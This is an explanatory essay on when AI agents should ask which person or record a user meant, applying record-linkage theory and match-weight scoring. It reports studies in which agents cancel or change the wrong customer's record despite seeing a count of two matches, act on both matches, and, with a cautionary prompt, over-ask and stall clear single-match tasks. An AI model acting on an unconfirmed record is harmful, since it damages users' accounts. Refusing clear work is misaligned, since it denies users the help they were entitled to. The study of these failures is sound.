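# Deciding when an AI agent must ask which person, file or record a user meant

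## The problem, and the three-way rule from record linkage

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as a booking system, an email account or a customer database. People give agents instructions in ordinary language, referring to people and things by name or description, whereas databases use identifiers. Often only one record fits what the user said and the agent can proceed, but it is harder to know what to do when more than one record fits.

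*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The agent's search returns one reservation along with a count of two matches. If the agent cancels the reservation it can see, it may cancel the flight of a different Sophia Silva.

The agent could instead open the second reservation, in case a date or destination shows which flight the user meant. It could also ask the user which flight to cancel, or decline to act. The best choice depends on how good the agent's evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do. Statisticians who link files of personal records have worked on a very similar choice since the 1950s, and much, but not all, of what they learned applies to agents.

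### The right action on the wrong record

The user asked for a cancellation, so cancelling is plainly the right kind of action. An agent that rebooked the flight would have misunderstood the request. It is still unclear which reservation to cancel.

Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, separate these two questions formally. They describe an action as a tool (a function of some other program, such as "send email"), the records the agent applies it to, and any remaining details. Let *t* be the tool the agent chose and *t\** the correct one. Let *e* be the record the agent chose and *e\** the one the user intended. They study the failure in which *t* = *t\** but *e* ≠ *e\**. A test that checks only whether the agent picked a suitable tool and called it in the correct format will count this case as a success.

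Babu and Indukuri's experiment shows that an agent can reliably choose the right tool and still often act on the wrong record. They wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers, and ran them on five language models with six methods of using tools. No method chose the wrong tool, but the methods that went straight to acting chose the wrong record in 24 to 26 percent of runs. They chose tasks with easily confused targets, so these figures do not estimate how often agents choose the wrong record in ordinary use.

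The *referent* is the person, file, account or other thing the user meant. A *candidate* is a record that could be the referent, given the request and what the agent can see. A *collision* occurs when two or more records fit the same description. A *wrong-entity action* is the right kind of action taken on the wrong record.

The agent draws its candidates from its *lookups*, the read-only searches it makes before it acts, so the candidates may not include the referent the user had in mind. In the Sophia Silva case, the count at least gives the agent a reason for caution, but some lookups return only the first match and don't indicate whether there are others. Zhao and colleagues took a standard test of retail agents and added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. When the lookup returned that second customer first, 13 agents changed the wrong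 customer's account in about a quarter of conversations.

### Where the rule came from

Halbert Dunn, the head of the US National Office of Vital Statistics, introduced the term *record linkage* in 1946, according to *Data Linkage in Australia*, a history of the field in that country. Dunn pictured each life as a book whose pages are the records of its main events, from birth to death, and linkage as assembling those pages into a volume. The term now means deciding which records in one or more files describe the same person or thing.

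Binette and Steorts (2022) point out in *(Almost) all of entity resolution* that Dunn saw this mainly as a logistical problem. If every record carried the person's birth certificate number, a central index could link them all. In practice most records lack that number, so somebody has to judge from names, dates and places whether records match. Users of AI agents create the same difficulty when they say "Sophia Silva" without giving the reservation number.

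*Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, published by Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues in 1959, describes what Binette and Steorts regard as the first automated method of record linkage. To study fertility in families with hereditary disease, Newcombe's team needed to know which births came from which marriages. Their files held records of 34,138 births in British Columbia in 1955 and 114,471 marriages in the province over ten years. They tested the method closely on about a fifth of these records.

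Two things made the work hard. First, records of the same couple often disagreed because a clerk had spelled a surname differently or the first and second names had been swapped. Such discrepancies appeared in about 10 percent of the linkages for live births. Second, two or more marriages could each have been that of the parents, which Newcombe and colleagues called ambiguous linkage. This tended to happen when both surnames were common, but it also happened with rare names, for instance when two brothers had married two sisters. Ambiguous linkage is effectively a collision, and they observed that it becomes more frequent as the population grows.

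Their computer calculated the odds that a birth and a marriage involved the same couple by adding up the evidence from each detail, a sum now called the match weight. It found about 98.3 percent of the linkages that the files allowed, and about 0.7 percent of its links were false. When the odds for or against a match were shorter than about 1,000 to 1, the researchers in effect set the pair aside for human review, going back to the original registration forms to compare full Christian names.

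### Three decisions and two errors

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, of Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, turned this practice into a theory ten years later. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, consider pairs of records, one from each file. Comparing the two records gives a list of agreements and disagreements: same surname, different street, birthplace missing, and so on. On the strength of that list, the statistician makes one of three decisions:

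- *Link*: accept the two records as describing the same thing.
- *Non-link*: reject the pair.
- *Possible link*: send the pair to *clerical review*, in which a person inspects what the computer could not settle.

Two kinds of error can follow. A *false match* is a pair accepted as the same thing when the records describe different things. A *missed match* is a pair rejected although both records describe the same thing. Fellegi and Sunter define a rate for each:

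- μ = P(link | the records describe different things)
- λ = P(non-link | the records describe the same thing)

The statistician fixes μ and λ in advance. The best rule within those limits is the one that sends the fewest pairs to review, and Fellegi and Sunter proved how to construct it.

The middle decision exists because some evidence is too weak to support either firm decision at the allowed error rates. *Matching and Record Linkage*, a guide Winkler wrote at the US Census Bureau, gives an example from a list of farms, in which one record reads "John K Smith, Jr, Rural Route 1" and another reads "John Smith, Rural Route 1". The second man may be the first, his father or his grandfather. Accepting every such pair would produce too many false matches, while rejecting them all would miss too many true ones. Sending these pairs to a clerk keeps both error rates within their limits.

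Anyone who tolerates high enough error rates can therefore do without review, which Fellegi and Sunter note as a special case of their theory. An agent that never asks is in the same position, even if its developer never considered what error rates to accept.

Cost is the reason not to send every pair to a clerk. Fellegi and Sunter expected manual review to be expensive, and they considered a linkage process "of doubtful utility" if many pairs needed it. Winkler describes the mailing list for the US Census of Agriculture, which had six million records. The software used in 1987 marked 28.9 percent of them as possible duplicates, and checking these took 14,000 hours, with as many as 75 clerks working over three months. Better software in 1992 cut the share needing review to 19.7 percent and the clerks' time to 6,500 hours, while the whole process caught more duplicates than before.

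### From two files to one request

In a 1967 article, Newcombe compared a computer linking records to a clerk filing letters from people who misspell their own surnames, use their middle names as first names and write from addresses other than their usual ones. An agent reading a user's request has much the same job, and the parts of the two problems correspond fairly well.

| Record linkage | An agent with a request |
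|---|---|
| Incoming record | The user's request, with whatever details it contains |
| Master file | The address book or database |
| Link | Act on the candidate |
| Possible link | Ask the user |
| Non-link | Rule the candidate out |
| Clerk | The user |
| False match | Wrong-entity action, if the agent goes ahead |
| Missed match | Ruling out the record the user meant |

The agent has grounds to decline the task, or to report that it found nobody suitable, when it has ruled out every candidate, not just one.

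The theory also treats each pair separately, which causes trouble in a collision. Both reservations agree perfectly with the name "Sophia Silva", so each could look like a sound link on its own, yet the user meant only one. Binette and Steorts describe the same weakness in record linkage, where a method that treats pairs as independent can link one birth to two marriages, even though it cannot come from both. An agent therefore has to compare the candidates with one another as well as with the request.

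An agent that is unsure doesn't always have to ask the user. Newcombe and colleagues could check the original registration forms, and an agent can often run another lookup. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent run a read-only search when one can settle the point, and ask the user when no search can.

### Where the comparison strains

The largest difference is who does the reviewing. A clerk was not present at the birth or marriage and has to infer the answer from paperwork, and even trained clerks were sometimes inconsistent. The user usually knows which Sophia Silva they meant, so one short reply can settle a question that searching could not. Record linkage comes closest to this when, as Winkler notes, names and addresses remain indeterminate and somebody may have to contact one of the businesses concerned.

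Asking does not always help, because the user may know whom they mean without knowing any detail that tells the records apart. In two thirds of the 87 tasks that Zhao and colleagues used from an adapted retail test, the simulated customer had only a name and a zip code to give, and a second customer shared both. A question was of little use in those tasks because the honest answer fitted both accounts.

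Asking also takes time from a user who handed the task to an agent to be rid of it, whereas reviewing doubtful pairs is the clerk's job. So *over-asking*, or asking when the request and the available records already show what the user meant, is a failing and not just excess caution.

A second difficulty is scale. Fellegi and Sunter stated that their error rates describe proportions over a long run of comparisons, and that they were not concerned with the chance of error in any particular one. They also proposed a way to estimate the necessary probabilities from the files themselves, but warned that the estimates could be unreliable unless the files were large. An agent with one request and a handful of candidates has no long run to learn from. The company that operates it may have one, if it handles many requests and tracks how they turned out, but a low average error rate does not guarantee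 that the agent will get a particular user's flight right.

Record linkage and an agent's choice also differ in what happens after the decision. Newcombe and colleagues thought their accuracy adequate for the statistical studies they had planned, since losing so few records could not in itself bias the results. They could also catch most of the errors later by checking whether the order of births within each family made sense. Linkage errors can be more serious than this. Binette and Steorts cite a Georgia law under which a typing error or a variant spelling could put a person's voter registration on hold. An agent's decision leads directly to an action on somebody's account, mailbox or files. If the action can be undone, the agent can act and tell the user about the doubt while there is still time to object; otherwise, it has to settle the doubt before acting.

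### The three Alexes

Suppose a user tells an agent, "send the contract to Alex from the launch." The address book contains Alex Chen, Alex Kumar and Alex Ortiz. It is clear which contract the user means, so only the recipient is uncertain. This request, which will serve as an example for the rest of the decision, adapts a case from Babu and Indukuri in which a user asks an agent to email Alex about a launch.

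The words "from the launch" are only a loose clue. They could describe someone who worked on the launch, attended it, or wrote to the user about it, and more than one Alex might fit. The user may also mean someone other than the three Alexes, perhaps an Alex from another company whom they met at the launch and never added to the address book. An agent that picks the best of the three would then send the contract to the wrong person, however carefully it compared them, and might not be able to get it back.

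The agent first has to find every record the user could have meant. It can then score how well each Alex fits the request and estimate how confident it should be, which is useful only if its confidence matches how often it is right. It also has to estimate how much harm sending the contract to the wrong person would do, and how much a question would bother the user. Its confidence and these two estimates determine whether it should send the contract, ask or decline. If it asks, the question has to separate the candidates, and the agent has to judge whether the answer did so. Developers can test and train agents on these steps before release, but the operator still has to find out afterwards how often the agent picks the wrong Alex.

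## Finding every record the user could have meant

If a search for "Alex" returns only Alex Chen, the agent has no reason to hesitate before sending the contract, even though the address book also lists Alex Kumar and Alex Ortiz. It can't recognize that the request is ambiguous until it learns that the other two exist.

### The pairs that nobody compares

Statisticians who link records leave out candidates on purpose, because comparing everything takes too long. Two files of 100,000 records each make 10 billion pairs, which Fellegi and Sunter considered beyond the economic capacity of even the largest computers of 1969. The usual solution, called *blocking*, is to sort both files into groups and compare records only when they fall in the same group. A common choice is to group people by the Soundex code of their surname, which is the surname's first letter and a few digits for the consonants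 that follow.

Suppose a birth record gives the mother's surname as Carr, while her marriage record has it as Kerr. The Soundex codes are C600 and K600, so the computer never compares the two records. Nobody has judged that they describe different women, but the outcome is the same as if somebody had. Fellegi and Sunter call such pairs "implicit positive non-links", and they worked out what these pairs do to the two error rates:

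- λ with blocking = λ + P(in different blocks, but a full comparison would have linked the pair or sent it to review | the records describe the same thing)
- μ with blocking = μ − P(in different blocks, but a full comparison would have linked the pair | the records describe different things)

Blocking raises the missed-match rate λ and lowers the false-match rate μ, since the computer can't wrongly accept a pair it never compares. If a full comparison would reject 2 percent of true matches, and blocking separates another 5 percent that the comparison would have accepted, the real missed-match rate is 7 percent. Later steps can't recover that 5 percent, because they only work on the pairs that blocking lets through.

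Statisticians seldom know how many true matches they lose by blocking, since measuring the loss means examining the pairs they chose to skip. Dasylva and Goussanou (2022), in *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage*, could measure it because they had data on 63,155 applicants for jobs in Canada's federal public service, each with two accounts and a known identifier. They set the identifier aside and compared accounts only if these shared a partial birth date and a Soundex code for the given name or surname. This cut nearly 4 billion pairs to 69,783 but lost 1,784 true matches, or 2.8 percent. They also cite a list of 176,000 businesses in which blocking lost an estimated 5.25 percent. *A Comparison of Blocking Methods for Record Linkage* (2014) found that some careless blocking rules never recovered more than 90 percent of the true matches in its test files.

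An agent's search also acts as a block. A search for "Alex" will miss Aleksandr Volkov, even if everyone at the launch called him Alex. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) measured this loss for coding agents, which have to find the file that needs changing before they can fix a fault. The study imitated the agents' usual keyword search on 500 real software problems. In 221 of them (44.2 percent), the results did not include the right file, so an agent could not have picked it however it ranked them. In one case, the description of the problem shared no words with the file's name or folder.

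Statisticians who link records choose the blocks within which they compare pairs, and they know that they have left other pairs out. An agent usually works with search tools that somebody else built, and it may be unable to tell whether a result is complete.

### Hidden, counted and listed

Zhao and colleagues tested how much this matters using 16 task templates, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight. Each template gave the agent tools to search, to open a record by its identifier, and to take one irreversible action. The *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions) described only the agent's role. The database held either one record that fitted the request or two that fitted equally well. When there were two, the agent had no good reason to act before asking the user.

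The researchers tested 36 agents built on earlier models from many companies, and three of the newest models available to them in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. They ran each agent 80 times per condition. The table shows how often the agents carried out the action.

| Matching records | What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
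| Two | The first record only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first record only, from a tool whose description mentioned this limit | 84% | 38–81% |
| Two | The first record, with a note that others might match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first record, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the search hid the second record, both groups acted about as often as when there was only one. It would be unfair to blame the models, because the tool that hid records had the same description as the tool that listed them all. An agent that relied on the description had good reason to think it had seen every record.

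The result for the count is more surprising, because there the agents had the information they needed. When the researchers asked them separately how many records matched, most agents answered correctly, yet most of these agents still acted in at least a quarter of the runs with a count. Qwen3 Coder Next gave the right number 99 percent of the time and still acted in 95 percent of runs. Several models mentioned the count in their reasoning before acting on the one record they could see.

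Most of the earlier agents did not open the second record, although it was only one more search away. They opened it in 855 of 2,880 runs and acted in 8 percent of those, compared with 74 percent of the runs where they left it unopened. This comparison can't prove that opening the record made the agents less likely to act, since a cautious agent might both look more and act less. The difference still averages 48 percentage points between runs of the same agent on the same task, but chance differences between runs could contribute to it. The gap between counting and listing is firmer evidence, because the researchers decided which the agent got.

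The newest models opened the counted record every time. This is a marked change from the agents that Petrova and colleagues observed in logs from a program that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers. When the program cut a long result short, none of those agents requested the rest. The logs cover only that program, and the researchers could not confirm the finding in the two outside sets of logs they obtained.

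Even with both records listed, six of the 36 earlier agents still acted in more than half of runs. Agents did worse on compound requests. When the user first named someone with a single reservation and then Sophia Silva, 29 of the 36 went ahead with the ambiguous part in at least a third of runs. In 87 percent of the runs where agents acted on that part, they acted on both matching records, which in this example would mean cancelling two people's flights.

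A user who sounds certain can also make an agent more likely to act when more than one record matches. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test after adding "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" to the request, while the search still returned a count of two. Among the 18 agents that reliably acted on a single record, acting rose from 65 to 78 percent. GLM-4.7 changed most. The added sentence reduced how often it opened the second record from 79 to 5 percent of runs and increased how often it acted from 9 to 95 percent.

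A false claim about the record the agent was about to act on had the opposite effect. In a parallel set of tasks, the user asked the agent, for example, to delete a folder whose record showed that it contained one item. Agents went ahead in 67 percent of runs when the user said nothing about the contents, but in only 28 percent when the user said the folder was empty. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents check what the user says against the record they are about to act on, but accept statements about other records without checking. The two sets of tasks differ in several other ways, so this remains a guess. The newest models acted on neither kind of false claim.

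### More reasoning, or a better prompt

One remedy for an agent that ignores counts is to let the model reason for longer. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the counted record rose from 8 to 95 percent. The share in which it acted on one of two matches fell from 95 to 3 percent, yet it still acted in 96 percent of runs when there was just one match. Extra reasoning therefore made this model more selective, not simply less likely to act overall. But it helped only when there was something definite to find. When the search results included only a note that other records might match, more reasoning did not make the models in this comparison act less.

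The other remedy is to add a few sentences to the system prompt. The researchers' version told the agent to act only within what the user's words authorized and, if the description fitted more than one record, to report what it had found and ask. When the count was two, this reduced how often the earlier agents acted from 54 to 9 percent.

Much of that improvement came from agents becoming reluctant to act at all. When the search listed a single matching record, Qwen3.5-27B acted in 95 percent of runs without the new instruction and 5 percent with it. With the instruction, 16 of the 36 agents over-asked severely, acting on a single clear match in at most a quarter of runs. Seven agents used the instruction as intended, including gpt-oss-120b, which always acted when there was one record and never when there were two. Six of those seven usually opened the second record before deciding, so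 the instruction worked best for agents that also inspected the records.

When the search hid the second record, the instruction did not help any agent distinguish cases with two records from cases with one. Each agent acted about as often in both cases, with a difference of at most 9 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove that something like this must happen.

### Why no prompt can reveal a hidden record

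Suppose there are two worlds, one with a single reservation for Sophia Silva and one with two. The user's request and the system prompt are the same in both. Whatever the agent has seen so far, each search it may make also has the same chance of returning any given result in both. The agent is then just as likely to act before asking its first question when there are two reservations as when there is one, whichever model it uses and however its developer has instructed it.

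The proof goes through the agent's moves in order. The agent starts with the same request and instructions in both worlds, so any given first move is equally likely in either. If that move is a search, the possible results and their probabilities are also the same. The agent then chooses its second move from the same information, so the argument applies again, and it continues to apply until the agent acts or asks. The agent is therefore as likely to act in one world as in the other.

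The argument holds only until the agent asks the user a question. The user may answer differently in the two worlds, so asking can help when searching can't.

Real databases rarely match this picture exactly. The reservation returned might have a different date or number depending on how many reservations there are, and an agent could in principle notice this. A looser version of the result covers these cases. If the probability of any set of possible histories of what the agent looked up and saw differs by at most ε between the two worlds, then *a*₁ and *a*₂ also differ by at most ε.

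A second result applies to anything a developer adds on top, such as a line in the prompt, a second model that reviews the decision, or a gate that can block the action. If the addition relies on the same lookups, it reduces how often the agent acts by the same amount whether there is one matching record or two. Suppose an agent acts 80 percent of the time in both cases. A new prompt that lowers this to 20 percent when there are two records will also lower it to 20 percent when there is one, so the agent will stop to ask users whose requests were clear. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common collisions are and how much harm a wrong action does, but no rewording of the prompt can make the agent act less often in one case without doing the same in the other.

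When every search result included a note that other records might match, the three newest models acted in 3, 14 and 9 percent of runs with two records, and in 4, 13 and 6 percent of runs with one. The note made them careful, but they couldn't use it to tell whether a second record existed, because it came with every result.

The same limit applies to the gate that Babu and Indukuri propose, which allows an action only if the best candidate scores well and is clearly ahead of the runner-up. If the search returned only one candidate, there is no runner-up to compare it with. Searching again doesn't help if every permitted search misses the same record. The developer has to supply a lookup whose result depends on whether another matching record exists, such as one that returns a count or a full list.

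### How many tools hide records

Zhao and colleagues also looked at how often existing tools leave agents in this position. They had a language model read the source code of 418 lookup tools. Some came from agent toolkits and from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside software. The rest came from five benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare agents.

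Many of these tools return no more than a fixed number of records. Of the MCP and toolkit tools with such a cap, 85 (40 percent) gave no count, "more results" marker or notice to show that more records might exist. For 73 of the 85, the underlying service did indicate whether there were more records, but the tool left this out. For example, the payments company Stripe includes a marker for further results in its own interface, but a tool for listing Stripe customers omits it.

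Nearly all of the 85 tools return at least ten records before cutting off, so a search that matched two people named Sophia Silva would show both. Far fewer than 40 percent of such tools would therefore hide the second one. Matches are more likely to be left out when a name is common and the database is large, as when a company directory lists 30 people called Alex and the tool returns ten. Only four of the 418 tools clearly returned just the first match for a detail that several records could share. Three of those were in benchmarks, including the name-and-zip-code search used in the retail test with a second customer.

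The benchmarks were worse overall, since none of their 82 capped tools gave any sign of further records. A developer who tests an agent only with such tools won't learn whether the agent would open a second record if a count revealed one.

The researchers chose the survey's servers and toolkits by hand and used models to label the tools. One of the researchers checked 20 tools and found both labels right for 18. The figures therefore show that tools often drop useful information, but they don't measure how often an agent in ordinary use meets a hidden record.

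The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does little to prevent the problem. The paging rules in its *Pagination* page cover a server's lists of its own tools, prompts and resources. Zhao and colleagues found no field in the protocol's June 2025 version for marking search results as partial, and suggest adding one.

### A working procedure

For the request to "send the contract to Alex from the launch", these findings suggest a sequence of steps.

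The agent should begin by searching widely. Babu and Indukuri advise keeping every plausible candidate at this stage, and suggest searching contacts, recent emails, calendar invitations and the staff directory. A search of the launch invitations might turn up Aleksandr Volkov, whom a search for "Alex" would miss. The order of the candidates matters less. Petrova and colleagues tested five models on lists of files that always included the right one, ordered in two different ways. The better ordering put the right file first in about 70 percent of cases instead of 50, but no model's accuracy changed by more than 3 percentage points. The researchers had told the models to ignore the order, so it may have more effect on agents without that instruction.

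Searching widely can also cause errors. In a simulation of linking homicide records, *A Generalized Fellegi-Sunter Framework for Multiple Record Linkage* (2012) found very large error rates when the computer compared every record with every other. The errors almost vanished when it compared only records of victims of the same sex killed in the same city. Relying on those two details was safe because the simulated files contained no mistakes in them. An agent can likewise narrow its search by facts it has good reason to trust. "From the launch" is too vague to narrow the search, so the agent should use it to compare the candidates after finding them.

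Wide retrieval doesn't prevent mistakes by itself. In Babu and Indukuri's experiment, agents that had to act on one record chose the wrong one just as often with a list of retrieved candidates as without one.

Next, the agent needs to know whether its results are complete. This depends mainly on whoever builds the search tool, who should make it return either every match or the total number of matches. If the tool does neither, the agent should treat a single result as one of an unknown number of matches. If a search returns ten people called Alex and no total, the right one may be missing, and a narrower search by department or employer could find that person.

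If the tool reports more records than it shows, the agent should open the others before it decides. Alex Kumar's entry might show that Kumar joined the company after the launch, in which case the agent would not need to ask the user. In customer service this can be risky, because the other records may belong to strangers whose details the agent should not read or repeat. It is safer there for the tool to compare the records itself and return only the one that matches a further detail from the user.

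The agent should always keep "none of these" as a candidate, because the search may have missed the right record. Every job applicant in Dasylva and Goussanou's study had two accounts. Blocking missed the partner of 1,784 accounts, and 1,659 of these had no candidate at all, even though the right record existed. An agent that finds nobody should therefore try a looser search before it tells the user that there is no such person.

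Another 116 accounts had exactly one candidate, which belonged to somebody else. Such a case would look easy to an agent. In that study, this happened in only about 0.2 percent of the accounts with a single candidate, but candidates had to share a birth date as well as a similar name. A search for a first name alone will nearly always find someone, so an agent is more likely to overlook that the right Alex is missing from the results.

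Babu and Indukuri's gate partly allows for this by requiring a minimum score, so it can reject every candidate even when one scores far above the rest. It is unclear how well agents do this in practice, because Babu and Indukuri included the intended record in every task that had a single right answer, and Zhao and colleagues' databases always contained at least one record that fitted the request.

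The agent should ask the user only about what it can't settle by looking things up. If the launch invitations include Alex Chen but neither of the others, the agent already has some evidence that the user meant Chen. If Chen and Ortiz both worked on the launch, and no email or file connects either of them with the contract, further searching is unlikely to help and the agent should ask.

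## Scoring how well each candidate fits the request

A clue such as Alex Chen's invitation to the launch is strong if the organizers invited only the launch team, but very weak if they invited half the company. Record linkage measures the strength of a clue with two probabilities for each *field*, or detail that two records can agree on.

### What one detail is worth

The *m-probability* is the chance that a field agrees when two records describe the same person. The *u-probability* is the chance that it agrees when they describe different people. Resnick gives month of birth as an example in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*. Two strangers share a birth month about one time in twelve, so the field's u-probability is about 0.083. Its m-probability should be at least 0.9, since one person's records disagree only when somebody has made a mistake.

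Dividing m by u gives the *likelihood ratio* for agreement. If m is 0.9, agreement on month of birth is about 10.8 times as likely for the same person as for two different people. The ratio for disagreement is (1 − m)/(1 − u), here about 0.11, so disagreement is about nine times as likely for two different people as for the same person.

A field that often agrees in true matches is of little use if it agrees almost as often in non-matches. In *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage*, Daggy, Xu and colleagues (2013) estimated both probabilities for a county health department's register of 779,466 patient records, comparing only records with the same first and last name. Sex agreed in about 70 percent of true matches and 66 percent of non-matches. Month of birth was far more useful because it agreed in 77 percent of true matches but only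 8 percent of non-matches.

### Why the weights add up

Fellegi and Sunter made the calculation manageable by assuming that the fields are independent once we know whether the pair is a true match. Among true matches, an error in the name does not make an error in the address more likely. Among non-matches, a chance agreement on the name does not make a chance agreement on the address more likely. The probability of a whole pattern of agreements is then the product of the probabilities for each field, and the ratios multiply as well:

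P(pattern | same person) / P(pattern | different people) = (m₁/u₁) × (m₂/u₂) × …

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the *match weight*:

match weight = log₂(m₁/u₁) + log₂(m₂/u₂) + …

When a field disagrees, the ratio is (1 − m)/(1 − u) instead of m/u. Each extra point of weight doubles the ratio. Month of birth adds 3.4 points if it agrees and subtracts 3.2 if it doesn't. A missing value usually adds nothing.

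A match weight leaves out how likely the match was before anyone compared the records, so it isn't a probability on its own. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the evidence are the *prior* odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Splink, a free record linkage program, does this by adding the logarithm of the prior odds to the weights of the fields. A weight of 20 makes the odds of a match about a million times higher, but if the candidate started out as one person in a million, the resulting odds are about even.

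### Rare names and common names

Agreement on a rare name is stronger evidence than agreement on a common one. Suppose a fraction *p* of people have a certain surname, and ignore spelling mistakes. The chance that two records of the same person both have that surname is *p*, and the chance for records of two unrelated people is *p* × *p*, so the ratio is 1/*p*. Agreement on a surname held by one person in 100 has a ratio of 100, or 6.6 points of weight. For a surname held by one in 10,000, the ratio is 10,000 and the weight is 13.3.

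The rarity of the matching values can account for nearly all of the evidence that two records match. Splink's documentation shows two records that agree on first name, surname and date of birth, with a total weight of 15.69. All three values are uncommon, and each adds about 5 points for its rarity. Without these adjustments the weight would be close to zero, or roughly even odds of a match.

Rare names can be given too much weight. In *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors*, Cardinal, Moore and colleagues (2023) built a system for linking British medical records and set a minimum name frequency of five in a million. Without some minimum, a name that hardly appears in the reference lists could add so much weight that it produced false matches.

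The name "Alex" doesn't help the agent choose between Alex Chen, Alex Kumar and Alex Ortiz, because all three have it. But the rarity of a name does affect how likely it is that the user meant someone outside the address book. A user who asks for Zebedee almost certainly means the only Zebedee in the address book, while one who asks for Alex could easily mean a fourth Alex who isn't listed there.

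### From separate pairs to one choice

Cardinal and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong when a computer scores each candidate separately. Suppose a population has two people named Alice and 98 named Bob, and we are looking for one of the Alices. Each Alice should get a probability of 0.5. The u-probability, which is the chance that someone other than the person we want has the same name, is 1/99, because one of the other 99 people is also called Alice. If we wrongly estimate it as 0.001, both Alices get a probability of 0.91.

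The user meant at most one of the candidates, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. An agent can enforce this by calculating them together:

P(candidate | evidence) = (prior × ratio of that candidate) / (sum of prior × ratio over all the options)

The options include "none of these", which has a ratio of 1 because each option's ratio is the probability of the evidence under that option divided by its probability under "none of these". If the user meant Chen, Chen's details agree with the request at the m rates, while Kumar's and Ortiz's agree only by chance, at the u rates. If the user meant none of the three, everyone's details agree only by chance. The terms for Kumar and Ortiz are the same in both cases, so they cancel and leave Chen's own ratio of m to u. This assumes that one candidate's details do not affect another's.

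Statisticians use the same structure when each record can have at most one partner. *Regression Analysis After Bipartite Bayesian Record Linkage* (2025) weights each available candidate in proportion to its likelihood ratio and includes a separate term for the possibility that the record has no partner.

### Working out which Alex

To apply this to "send the contract to Alex from the launch", suppose the agent checks whether each Alex worked on the launch and whether the user has been in contact with them in the past two weeks. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that when users describe somebody this way, the person they mean worked on the project 90 percent of the time (m = 0.9), while 10 percent of other people did (u = 0.1). The person they mean is a recent contact 70 percent of the time (m = 0.7), while 20 percent of other people are (u = 0.2).

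The ratio is therefore 9 for working on the launch and 0.111 for not working on it. It is 3.5 for recent contact and 0.375 for no recent contact.

| Option | Launch | Recent contact | Ratio | Prior | Prior × ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Chen | Yes | Yes | 9 × 3.5 = 31.5 | 0.30 | 9.45 | 0.84 |
| Alex Kumar | Yes | No | 9 × 0.375 = 3.375 | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.15 |
| Alex Ortiz | No | Yes | 0.111 × 3.5 = 0.389 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
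| None of these | – | – | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

Kumar was ahead before the agent looked at the evidence, but Chen now leads by a wide margin. Both worked on the launch, so it didn't affect their ranking. Chen leads only because of the recent contact, which is fairly weak evidence. Whether 0.84 is high enough to send the contract depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the figure is reliable.

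### Where the priors come from

The user's history is the natural source for the priors. Kumar's prior of 0.50 could mean that half of the messages the user sent to an Alex over the past year went to Kumar. The prior for "none of these" could be based on how often the user's past requests were about someone missing from the address book, and it should be higher for common names.

The answer can be quite sensitive to these numbers. If the user writes to Kumar even more often, so that Kumar's prior is 0.70 and Chen's is 0.10, the same evidence gives Chen a probability of only 0.56 and Kumar 0.42.

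A prior based on message counts can mislead because it mixes every kind of message. The user may write to Kumar daily about lunch but send contracts only to Chen. Past contracts would be a better guide, but there may be too few of them to rely on. Message counts would also give a new colleague whom the user has never messaged a prior of zero, which no amount of evidence could raise. An agent should therefore give every candidate at least a small prior.

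The agent also has to avoid counting the same messages twice. If last week's emails to Chen raise Chen's prior and also count as recent contact, Chen's score will be too high.

Developers could estimate the m- and u-probabilities from past requests where they know whom the user meant, but these estimates may not carry over from one group of users to another. Winkler reports in *Machine Learning and Record Linkage* that the best values for matching US census records differed significantly even between a city and its neighboring suburbs, largely because typing errors were more common in some places than others.

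### When two clues are partly the same clue

Suppose the agent counts recent emails and recent meetings as separate fields, each with an m of 0.7 and a u of 0.2, but the user meets exactly the people they email. The second field adds no information, so Chen's probability should stay at 0.84. If the agent treats the fields as independent, it multiplies by the contact ratio twice and gets 0.97.

Weaker dependence also matters. People who work on a launch together tend to email each other, so the two fields in the table are probably related. Suppose half of the other people who worked on the launch are recent contacts, instead of the one in five that independence implies. The chance that someone the user did not mean has both features rises from 0.02 to 0.05, and Chen's ratio falls from 31.5 to 12.6. Kumar's ratio rises to 5.4, because fewer of the other people worked on the launch without being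 recent contacts. Chen's probability drops from 0.84 to 0.57. The drop is smaller if the two features also go together among the people users do mean, but 0.84 would still be too high.

In real records, a match on one field often makes a match on another more likely. Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic record linkage* (2015) that two records with the same postal code are also more likely to share a street and a county. Resnick notes that different people who share a first name are more likely to share a last name too, because names vary by ethnicity.

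Daggy and colleagues measured the dependence between fields in their patient register by comparing each pair's observed correlation with the one the independence model predicted. Most of the differences lay between −0.03 and 0.05, but the difference for telephone number and zip code was 0.155. The independence model classified 1,152 record pairs as matches. When the researchers allowed for the link between telephone number and zip code, the number fell to 1,082. The 70 extra matches are probably false, but the researchers did not check which pairs truly matched.

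*CVPL* (2026), which studies how easily someone could link protected data back to individuals, found a much larger effect. In its experiment, which deliberately preserved the correlations between fields, Fellegi and Sunter's method linked 93 percent of the records, but only 13 percent of the links were correct.

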